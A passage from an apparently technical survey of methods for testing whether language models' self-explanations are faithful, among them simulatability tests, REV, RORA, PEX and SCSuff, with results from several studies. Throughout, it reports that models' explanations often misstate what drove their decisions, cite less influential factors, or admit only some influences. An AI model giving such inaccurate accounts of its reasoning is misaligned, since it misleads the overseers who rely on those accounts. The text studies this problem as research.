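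Such high rates make the score unstable. With 1,000 examples and 97% leakage, the non-leaking group has only 30 examples but half the weight, so changing one prediction in it moves the score by 0.017, compared with 0.0005 in the leaking group. The grouping is also imperfect, because a simulator that guesses among three possible answers will be right a third of the time, and those examples count as leaking too.

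Hase and colleagues compared four ways of generating explanations and found that explanations from the best one scored close to human-written ones. Models that wrote an explanation to fit a given answer did better than models that wrote one from the input alone.

### Explanations that disappear before the test

Pruthi and colleagues proposed another defence against leakage in 2022. They train a student model to imitate a teacher model, and the student sees the teacher's explanations during training but not at test time. If this student predicts the teacher better than a student trained without explanations, it must have learned something from them that carries over to new inputs.

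Removing the explanations at test time stops them from giving away the answers, but codes can still help in training. The rule "c as code" shows $c$ when the three coins favour the label 1 and nothing otherwise. Suppose two students each see all eight possible tosses once and memorise them. A student that sees only the labels learns the wrong answer for about 10% of the tosses, because the labels are noisy. A student that can read the code learns the favoured label for every toss, and keeps that advantage after the explanations are removed. However, the rule's likelihood score is no better than the score for showing nothing.

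*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied the teacher–student test to models that answer questions about a passage. Step-by-step reasoning was the only type of explanation that consistently improved the student. Highlighted parts of the passage helped another language model that could read them at test time, but those gains often did not carry over to the student.

### Predicting the model on changed inputs

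An explanation can also leak less if the reader has to predict the model on a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this test to language models that explain their own answers. Suppose a model says that dolphins can swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to say that starfish can swim too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though starfish really can't swim.

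The paper measures an explanation's precision and generality. Precision is how often the reader's inference matches the model's answer on new questions to which the explanation applies. Generality is the diversity of those questions, measured as one minus their average similarity to one another. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question can be precise but not very useful.

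In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer outputs, where nobody could predict the exact wording. They had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and answer medical questions, then break each of its explanations into separate claims, such as "the summary should mention the key event". The model also wrote three new inputs for each explanation. Human annotators checked whether the explanation applied to each new input and how many of its claims held for the new output.

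| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Reasoning before the answer | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Written after the answer | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Reasoning before the answer | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | Written after the answer | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo broke down 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, which could have distorted the medical results. So Limpijankit and colleagues also generated outputs with the explanation as an instruction, and precision rose to 1.00. This suggests that the method can detect when a model follows its explanation, and that the model often didn't follow its explanation in the medical task.

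The high precision for news is weak evidence that the explanations help, because even without an explanation, most people would expect a summary to mention the key event. Measuring what an explanation adds requires comparing predictions made with and without it.

### Do self-explanations help?

Two studies from 2026 make that comparison and reach different results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, then saw the same material with the model's explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. That gain would be distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 50 predictions had changed between right and wrong.

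The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations helped, especially when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question. Others distracted people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led one participant to conclude wrongly that the model would call police work dangerous.

Language models that took the same test gained far more than people did. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models could decline to predict, so part of the gain may come from declining less often. A model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions that people also answered, so a model is a poor substitute for a human reader.

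Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used only language models as readers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the unnatural inputs that artificial edits can produce. Five reader models, several of them also among the 18, predicted a tested model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation.

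Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because the rise closes 10 of the 30 points left to 100%. The average gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. By subject, it ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

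For the ten models with reported figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. It swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether these explanations draw on information available only to the model itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. The drop was statistically significant for all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. However, explanations from other models still produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the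 benefit apparently comes from general knowledge of what usually matters in such cases.

Hong and Roth's comparison of explanation types supports this. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages, with GPT-5-mini as the reader. The table shows the change in the percentage of exact matches with the explained model's answer, as a range across three small models:

| Explanation | Change in exact matches |
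|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |

The Llama model's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points for that model's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Highlighted sentences also helped the reader predict the model, which is surprising because the reader already had the whole passage.

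If simulatability is a good measure, it might also be a good training target. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict its answers. In one setting, the question included a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the second model had to predict what the first would answer without it. Training improved detection of the hint's influence by 35 points, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On more general changes to the question, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The 35-point gain didn't extend to hints that argue against an answer, so the model may have learned to admit a particular kind of influence without becoming much more open about its reasoning.

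### Checking for a word instead of asking a reader

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Siegel, Heess and colleagues tested self-explanations from 75 models without using a reader. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the inserted word. In one example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. A model was 99.8% sure that the text didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", the model became 93.8% sure that he was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention "greyish".

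An earlier form of this test counted only how often explanations mention the words that changed an answer. A model could get a perfect result by repeating the whole question, much as an explanation that shows every input reaches the maximum likelihood score. Siegel and colleagues also count mentions of words that made no difference. They ask for explanations of different lengths and combine the two rates into an AUROC, which is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence.

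They made 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets, and larger models did better within each family. Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among proprietary models. The two results are compatible because an explanation can mention the word that changed the answer without helping a reader predict what the model will do next.

### How these tests differ from the likelihood score

The likelihood score can use either actual outcomes or the model's outputs as labels, but simulatability always concerns the model's outputs. Readers may confuse outcomes with outputs. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) warns that it is hard to ensure people predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world. If the model is usually right, a reader who just answers the question will seem to understand the model. Hase and Bansal's balanced test inputs reduce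 this problem, and Hase and Potts do something similar by keeping general questions on which the two models disagree about the correct answer.

The biggest difference is in who makes the prediction. The likelihood score uses the true probability of the label given the selected values, or a fitted estimate of it. A reader in a simulation test usually sees the whole input, and a selection computed from that input can't add information about it:

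$$q(y \mid x, e(x)) = q(y \mid x).$$

A reader who already knew the model perfectly would therefore gain nothing from the selection. Simulatability measures how much an explanation makes up for what a particular reader doesn't know, so the same explanation can score differently with different readers. This may be one reason the stronger model gained less than the weaker one in Hong and Roth's study.

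*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) shows that a fitted predictor can be considerably more accurate than people. It repeated Hase and Bansal's forward test with a trained model in place of the participants. After 16 training examples, the trained model was right 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with Anchor and 82.3% with no explanation. People were right 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7% of the time, so the order of the conditions was the same. With 1,000 examples, the trained model reached 100% with LIME, perhaps because it had learned to calculate the output from LIME's numbers.

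The likelihood score grades an explanation on the input it explains. Most of the tests in this section use new inputs, so they also reward explanations that teach the reader a general rule. Their results also depend on which new inputs the researchers choose. In Hong and Roth's human study, the change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +6 points across seven ways of altering a question.

Leakage also means different things in the two settings. In leakage-adjusted simulatability, an explanation leaks when a reader can guess the label correctly from it alone. "Complete" allows this on 90% of tosses, so those tosses go in the leaking group, but the likelihood score rewards it. The likelihood score treats information carried by the choice of inputs as leakage and excludes it. Hase and colleagues' simulator can use this information because it trains on the explanations and can learn a code, as a retrained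 score can. The adjustment limits how much the code counts but doesn't remove it. Tests with untrained readers offer some protection, because people who have never seen the code can't use it.

### Two explanations that the tests rank in opposite orders

For example, a model might take the states of twenty switches as input and output 1 when an odd number of the first five are on. The other fifteen have no effect. An explanation that always shows the first five switches determines the output completely, so its likelihood score is 0, the maximum. Because it shows the same five switches for every input, the choice of switches can't encode anything.

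A reader who sees this explanation learns which switches matter but not how they determine the output. Unless they discover the rule, they will predict new outputs no better than chance. Counterfactual questions are even harder, because flipping any one of the five switches always changes the output. Someone who assumes the majority of the switches determines the output will often expect a single flip to make no difference, and will be wrong each time.

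The three coins also give an example of the opposite case. A reader knows that the model copies either $a$ or $b$ with probability 0.9, but not what determines the choice. When $a$ and $b$ match, which is half the time, the reader predicts the output correctly in 90% of cases. When they differ, the reader can only guess, so overall accuracy is 70%.

If the reader now sees some complete tosses with their outputs, and $c$ is highlighted in each, they have a good chance of noticing that the output tends to follow $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. Accuracy on new tosses then rises to 90%, the highest possible, and the normalised gain is two thirds. But the explanation is "always c", which has a likelihood score of −0.693, the same as showing nothing. Telling the reader the rule in a sentence would work even better, but the likelihood score can't be applied to a sentence that shows no input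 values.

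## Can free-text explanations be scored in the same way?

A written explanation doesn't select values from the input, and the likelihood score is based on those values. If a model calls a film review negative "because the plot drags", those words may not appear in the review. To calculate the label's probability given that explanation, we would need to know which other reviews it could describe and how common each one is.

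Text can also state the label outright, as in "The review is negative because it criticises the film." A selection, by contrast, can give away the label only through a code, which the evaluator model never learns because it trains on random masks. Hiding random words in the text would not solve this problem, since the words that state the label are often the same ones that give a reason.

### Information that a particular reader can use

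Mutual information is a poor measure of a written explanation. Text computed from an input can't contain information about the label that the input lacks, so the full input would always score at least as high as any explanation of it.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed an alternative called V-information, or usable information, which depends on who is reading. We choose a family $V$ of predictors, such as all logistic regressions, or every network that one can get by fine-tuning a certain language model. For a piece of evidence $z$,

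$$H_V(y \mid z) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\ln f(y \mid z)], \qquad I_V(z \to y) = H_V(y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(y \mid z),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no evidence. If $V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. A smaller family extracts the same amount or less, as long as it can still forecast the label's overall frequency.

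Take the model from the previous section whose output is 1 when an odd number of the first five switches are on, and suppose each switch is on half the time. The switches determine the output, so their mutual information with it is 0.693 nats. A logistic regression, which gives each switch a weight and adds them up, can do no better than forecasting 0.5, so the usable information for logistic regression is zero. If we add an input for whether an odd number of those five switches are on, it can predict the output almost perfectly. Processing an input can create usable information even though it can't create mutual information, and a good written explanation helps its reader in this way.

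The estimated likelihood score also depends on a family of predictors, because the evaluator is a particular network. That dependence is a source of error, because the score is meant to estimate the true $q(y \mid x_v)$. In the score for free-text explanations, the dependence is part of the definition, so the same explanation can be informative for a small language model and uninformative for a large one.

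### Taking out the stated answer

For nearly any reader, the most usable explanation is one that states the label. REV, a score that Hanjie Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to subtract this advantage. For each example, it uses a baseline text $b$ that combines the question and the answer in a statement without giving a reason. If the question is where to keep milk cold and the answer is a fridge, the baseline could be "Milk stays cold in a fridge." The score of an explanation $r$ is then

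$$\text{REV}(r) = \ln f(y \mid r, b) - \ln g(y \mid b),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are fine-tuned language models. One reads both texts and the other reads only the baseline. The average of this score estimates the usable information that $r$ adds to $b$, so an explanation that merely repeats the baseline should score about zero.

The subtraction removes only the information that the baseline already provides to the model. Suppose $g$ gives the right answer a probability of 0.85 with the baseline, and an explanation that states the answer more bluntly raises it to 0.95. That explanation gets a REV score of 0.111 nats, the same as a real reason with the same effect. If the probability with the baseline is already 0.98, even an excellent reason can score at most 0.020 nats.

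RORA, published by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, instead tries to build an evaluator that can't use the giveaway words. It assumes that leaked answers are easy to exploit, so even a small model will find them:

1. Train a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone.
2. Use a feature attribution method to find the words that the small model relies on.
3. Rewrite those words so that they point to a different label.
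4. Train a larger evaluator on the original and rewritten explanations, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on the words that changed.
5. Measure how much an explanation raises this evaluator's log-probability for the label, compared with a baseline.

RORA still measures usable information, but for a family of readers that ignore the leak. Its training resembles that of InvRat, described earlier, except that RORA creates the second environment artificially. Jiang and colleagues report that RORA resists leakage better than earlier scores and agrees well with human judgement.

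The weak point is the assumption that anything easy to exploit is a leak. In the earlier example about marathon runners, an evaluator that ignores the word "exhausted" loses most of the reason along with the answer. The small model may also fail to detect an explanation that gives away the answer by describing it indirectly. Leakage-adjusted simulatability has a similar difficulty with reasons that contain the answer.

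REV and RORA both measure how well a text supports a label. Neither tests whether the model relied on the reason given, so a model that can generate a fluent argument for any answer could score well on both.

### Does the explanation favour the prediction?

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 explained why a hotel review was truthful and also why it was deceptive. Both explanations cited the review's positive language. A reason that supports opposite predictions equally well can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

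Their measure, PEX (for prediction-explanation consistency), is based on the weight of evidence, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two hypotheses. For a question $x$, a prediction $a$, its opposite $\neg a$ and an explanation $e$,

$$C(e) = \log \frac{M(e \mid x, a)}{M(e \mid x, \neg a)} = \log \frac{M(a \mid x, e)}{M(\neg a \mid x, e)} - \log \frac{M(a \mid x)}{M(\neg a \mid x)},$$

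where $M$ is the model's probability. By Bayes' rule, the score is the amount by which the explanation shifts the model's log-odds towards its prediction. The two forms are equal for coherent probabilities, which language models don't necessarily have. Zhao and Daumé use the right-hand form, because estimates of the probability of a long text are less reliable and vary with its length.

Zhao and Daumé tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Yi-1.5-9B, all far weaker than 2026 models, on detecting fake reviews, using 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon. Without further training, Mistral and Llama-2 did little better than chance, so the researchers first fine-tuned all three models on the task. The score was below zero for 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's, meaning that adding the explanation to the model's input lowered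 its confidence in its own prediction.

These rates may make the problem look worse than it is. Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns a 99% probability to a review being fake, and the probability falls to 97% when the prompt includes an explanation. With natural logarithms, the score is −1.1, which counts as inconsistent even though the probability fell by only two percentage points. The fine-tuning prompts contained no explanations, so the unfamiliar format alone could lower the probability. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text would show how much of the effect comes from the format.

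The score also varies with the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé compared three prompt formats and described the rank correlations between them as relatively robust. The correlation was lowest between two formats used with Mistral, at 0.21 to 0.33. At that level, the two formats put a little under two thirds of pairs of explanations in the same order, compared with half by chance.

PEX can still be useful for training. Zhao and Daumé generated 80 explanations for each review and trained the models to prefer those with the highest scores over those with the lowest. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, although Mistral's average on the hotel reviews stayed below zero. They then ran the teacher–student test from the previous section, in which a student sees the explanations only during training. The table shows how well the students predicted the teacher on new reviews, as F1 scores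 out of 100:

| Student learns from | Mistral, hotels | Llama-2, hotels | Yi-1.5, hotels | Mistral, products | Llama-2, products | Yi-1.5, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 55.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 67.8 |
| Predictions and ordinary explanations | 66.2 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 75.5 |
| Predictions and PEX-trained explanations | 69.8 | 63.4 | 70.9 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 85.2 |

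The PEX-trained explanations did best in all six comparisons. Every student also received the teacher's predictions, so an explanation that only restated the prediction would have added no information. These results are better evidence for PEX than the scores are, though the students learned from only 10 or 20 examples. Zhao and Daumé kept the number small because a student with many examples can learn enough from the predictions alone.

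PEX does not penalise stating the answer, so "This review is fake" could shift the odds as much as a good reason. As with simulatability, a perfect forecaster would gain nothing from an explanation, so every explanation would score zero. PEX therefore depends on the model missing some information when it first reads the input. It measures whether a text would shift the model's odds, not whether the text reports what led to the prediction.

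### Sufficiency depends on which inputs are possible

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) stays closer to the likelihood score. Nguyen and Ranganath also worked on the definition of encoding. An explanation reaches the score's ceiling when the selected values give the same prediction as the whole input, and the new measure starts from this condition. The prediction from the selected values is an average over all inputs that share them.

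Text has no shared values to hold fixed, so Nguyen and colleagues average over the other inputs that could have the same explanation. An explanation $e$ of an input $x$ is sufficient if

$$q(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\big[q(y \mid x') \mid e\big],$$

where $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's output distribution and $p$ is a distribution of inputs. There is an older test along these lines. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes a 2022 method by Dasgupta and colleagues that uses other inputs with matching explanations to check whether the outcomes are consistent.

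The distribution $p$ matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the model's output is not constant among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution and insufficient under another. The coin example shows why. Take the toss $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$, for which the model gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9, and suppose the explanation is "the first coin landed on 1". The table shows the average prediction for other tosses that fit this sentence, with $b$ always a fair coin:

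| How often $c$ is 1 | Average probability of label 1 | KL divergence from the original prediction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.368 |
| Half the time | 0.70 | 0.116 |
| 90% of the time | 0.86 | 0.007 |
| Always | 0.90 | 0 |

The explanation goes from badly insufficient to perfectly sufficient, even though the model, the toss and the sentence are the same in every row. If the sentence were "the first coin landed on 1, and the third coin landed on 1, so the label follows the first", the average would be 0.9 under any distribution.

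For selections, researchers usually take $p$ to be the population that the data came from. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because people can give it any text at all. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that anyone who evaluates its explanations has to specify the distribution, and they propose letting the model supply it. The procedure, called SCSuff for self-consistent sufficiency, has five steps:

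1. Give the model the input with a task prompt, and record its output.
2. Give it the same input with a prompt that asks for an explanation.
3. Give it the explanation with another prompt that asks for alternative inputs that fit.
4. Give it each alternative input with the original task prompt.
5. Compare the distribution of the new outputs with the distribution for the original input.

Suppose a model reads a patient's record, predicts respiratory failure and gives an irregular heartbeat as the reason. It would then write other records that fit this explanation. If it predicts respiratory failure much less often from those records, the irregular heartbeat can't be the full reason for the original prediction.

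Nguyen and colleagues designed SCSuff to avoid the limits of two existing kinds of test. A targeted test adds something to the input, such as a hint that the answer is (A), then checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint. It can only detect influences that the researcher thought to test. An attribution test scores how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores, so it does not assess what the explanation says. SCSuff needs no list of suspected influences, and its results matched those of the targeted tests where both applied.

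It shares one limit with them. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether an explanation describes the model's inner workings. The name SCSuff reflects this limit. If an explanation fails the test, something it left out affects the output, but the test doesn't identify what.

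### What Nguyen and colleagues found

The explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models wrote the alternative inputs themselves. Nguyen and colleagues call this a favourable setting, because a model only has to be consistent with its own interpretation of its explanation. They also confirmed by experiment that an explanation's sufficiency can change with the input distribution.

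SCSuff was only weakly correlated with model size, accuracy and output entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. An earlier version of the work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, described SCSuff as uncorrelated with all three. The weak correlations across existing models don't rule out that training aimed at sufficiency would help.

The result for accuracy has some independent support. *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared explanations with scores for how much each input feature mattered, and found that the consistency between the two barely differed between correct and incorrect predictions. This compares individual answers rather than models, but it also suggests that being right and explaining well are largely separate abilities.

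Nguyen and colleagues also found that a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, can predict which explanations get the highest and lowest SCSuff scores. They suggest using this to detect and improve explanations. It would be useful as a quick screening test, since computing SCSuff itself takes many runs of the model. But the result doesn't show that a model can tell when its explanations are incomplete. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested a similar claim, that models can predict which of two conflicting beliefs will win out. Simple predictors given only the names involved, without their context, did as well as the models or better. The hidden states may likewise reflect only that some kinds of question are harder to explain. Telling the best explanations from the worst is also easier than ranking those in between.

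### What if the alternative inputs are unrealistic?

A model's idea of a typical input may be wrong, and this can give an incomplete explanation a high score. In the coin example, a model that always writes tosses with $c = 1$ will give "the first coin landed on 1" a perfect score. But half of real tosses have $c = 0$, so the explanation isn't sufficient for a user who sees them. A high score therefore means that the explanation is complete for someone who shares the model's assumptions, which the explanation doesn't state. Almost any explanation will also get a high score if the alternatives are close copies of the original input.

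A low score is harder to dismiss, because the model itself supplied the inputs that produced different outputs. But it may reflect bad alternative inputs rather than a bad explanation. The model might write inputs that don't fit the explanation, or garbled ones that it handles erratically. The closest evidence on this skill comes from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which found that models are unreliable when asked to write altered inputs that would have changed their own decisions. Writing alternatives that fit an explanation, as SCSuff requires, is a different task but draws on similar abilities.

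Outputs can also change for trivial reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Comparing distributions deals with the variation between runs, but not with sensitivity to wording, which can be large. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models rate how risky a prompt was on a five-point scale. When they replaced a risky passage with another that expressed the same kind of risk, the rating changed about 31% of the time.

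Some of these problems are easy to check for. Researchers could paraphrase the original input to measure how much the output varies when nothing relevant has changed. A second model or a person could judge whether the alternatives fit the explanation. Where real inputs are available, researchers could select those that fit and compare the result with SCSuff. If an explanation fails with both real and model-written inputs, by more than paraphrasing can account for, it very probably leaves something out.

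An explanation can also meet the sufficiency condition by stating the answer, and realistic alternatives would not fix this. If a model explains a "positive" verdict by saying that the review is positive, the alternatives will be other positive reviews, and the verdict will be the same. In the coin example, "the coins favour the label 1" is sufficient under every distribution, although it doesn't mention any individual coin. If we want a reason and not just an answer, we therefore have to combine sufficiency with something like REV's subtraction.

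The general condition also treats encoding differently from the likelihood score. Under "switching", every input that could have the explanation $a = 1$ also has $c = 1$, so the model predicts 0.9 for all of them. "Switching" is therefore sufficient by the general condition, and it also gets the maximum retrained score. In practice, SCSuff avoids this if the model interprets the explanation literally when it writes alternatives, because it will then include tosses with $c = 0$. If the model can decode its own explanation, SCSuff does not detect the encoding.

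### How short can a sufficient explanation be?

Like a selection, a written explanation needs a size limit, since it could otherwise quote the whole input. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, frame the choice as

$$\max_z\ I(z; y) - \beta\, I(x; z),$$

where $z$ is the explanation and $\beta$ is the price of each nat that it retains about the input. They can't compute these quantities for language models, so they use stand-ins. For the first term, they use the probability that a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, gives to the correct answer after reading the question, the options and the explanation. For the second, they use length.

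Zahedzadeh and Bahrak had seven inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, explain their answers to 2,590 difficult multiple-choice science questions, in English and in a Persian translation. The models then rewrote each explanation to be 10% shorter, 20% shorter and so on up to 90%. To limit leakage of the answer, they masked option letters and any option text that an explanation copied word for word, though this would not remove a paraphrase of the answer. Shorter explanations often remained sufficient, but extreme shortening reduced performance.

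This finding is less informative than it sounds because the small model could often answer correctly without an explanation. In English, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 80.71% from the question and options alone, so an explanation could add at most about 19 points. The Persian baseline is puzzling because the small model picked the right option 47.85% of the time but gave it an average probability of 72.82%. When the model picks a wrong option, the right one can have a probability of at most 50%, so the average could not exceed 73.9%. To get that close, the model would have to be almost certain whenever it was right and almost evenly split between two options whenever it was wrong. It seems more likely that the two figures come from different procedures.

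Zahedzadeh and Bahrak also define sufficiency differently from SCSuff. Their reader sees the original question, and the label is the correct answer, so they measure how much the explanation helps with the task. Under SCSuff, alternative inputs are written from the explanation, and the label is the model's own output. Removing a detail from an explanation lets more alternative inputs fit it, which can make it insufficient under SCSuff even if a reader who sees the question doesn't need that detail.

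### Are the factors that a model cites the ones that matter?

Pawar and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of free text by having models choose, from a fixed list, the three factors that most influenced each decision. In one task, models matched each of 100 invented clients to one of 13 financial advisors, using profiles with 18 fields such as age and financial goals. In the other, they rated 100 prompts that each contained three or four risky passages of different kinds.

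Pawar and colleagues then measured the influence of each factor $f$ directly. Write $M(x)$ for the model's decision on input $x$, $x_{-f}$ for the input with only that factor changed or removed, and $x_{+f}$ for the input with that factor kept and the other changeable ones removed. Then

$$\text{necessity}(f) = \Pr\big[M(x_{-f}) \neq M(x)\big], \qquad \text{sufficiency}(f) = \Pr\big[M(x_{+f}) = M(x)\big],$$

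which they estimated from three runs for each altered input. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, the last at four levels of reasoning effort, which they count as separate models. The table gives averages over all eight:

| Measure | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
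| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses where an uncited factor beats a cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses where an uncited factor beats a cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models' rankings contain some information, but a supervisor who relied on them would often look at the wrong factor. When rating prompts, models cited attempts to bypass their safety rules more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on their ratings.

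The last two rows are not directly comparable between the two tasks. A client profile has 15 uncited fields, and any one of them only has to exceed the weakest of the three cited factors. With three runs per factor, some will do so by chance. In a prompt with three or four risky passages, at most one is uncited if the model cites passages that are actually present.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. On the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest effort. For prompts, it fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited factors improved less steadily. On the advisor task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort. Extra reasoning may therefore improve some aspects of an explanation, which qualifies the finding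 that size and accuracy make little difference.

The sufficiency figures for advisors need the most caution. Pawar and colleagues tested a field by replacing the other 17 with a marker for "unknown". The resulting profiles are unlike any real client's, a problem that Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) also identify in other tests that remove features. SCSuff fills in the missing parts instead, but may fill them in badly.

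Testing for necessity requires less drastic changes than testing for sufficiency, and it can detect an omission that a sufficiency test misses. In the earlier toss, $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$, changing $c$ makes the label follow $b$ and reverses the model's most likely output. So $c$ counts as necessary on this toss, even though "switching" never shows it. Changing $c$ makes no difference when $a$ and $b$ match, so the test has to cover several tosses. A necessity test would also have exposed the omission in Llama 3's word selections, because removing the final sentence, which swapped the adjectives, would have reversed the verdict on the film.
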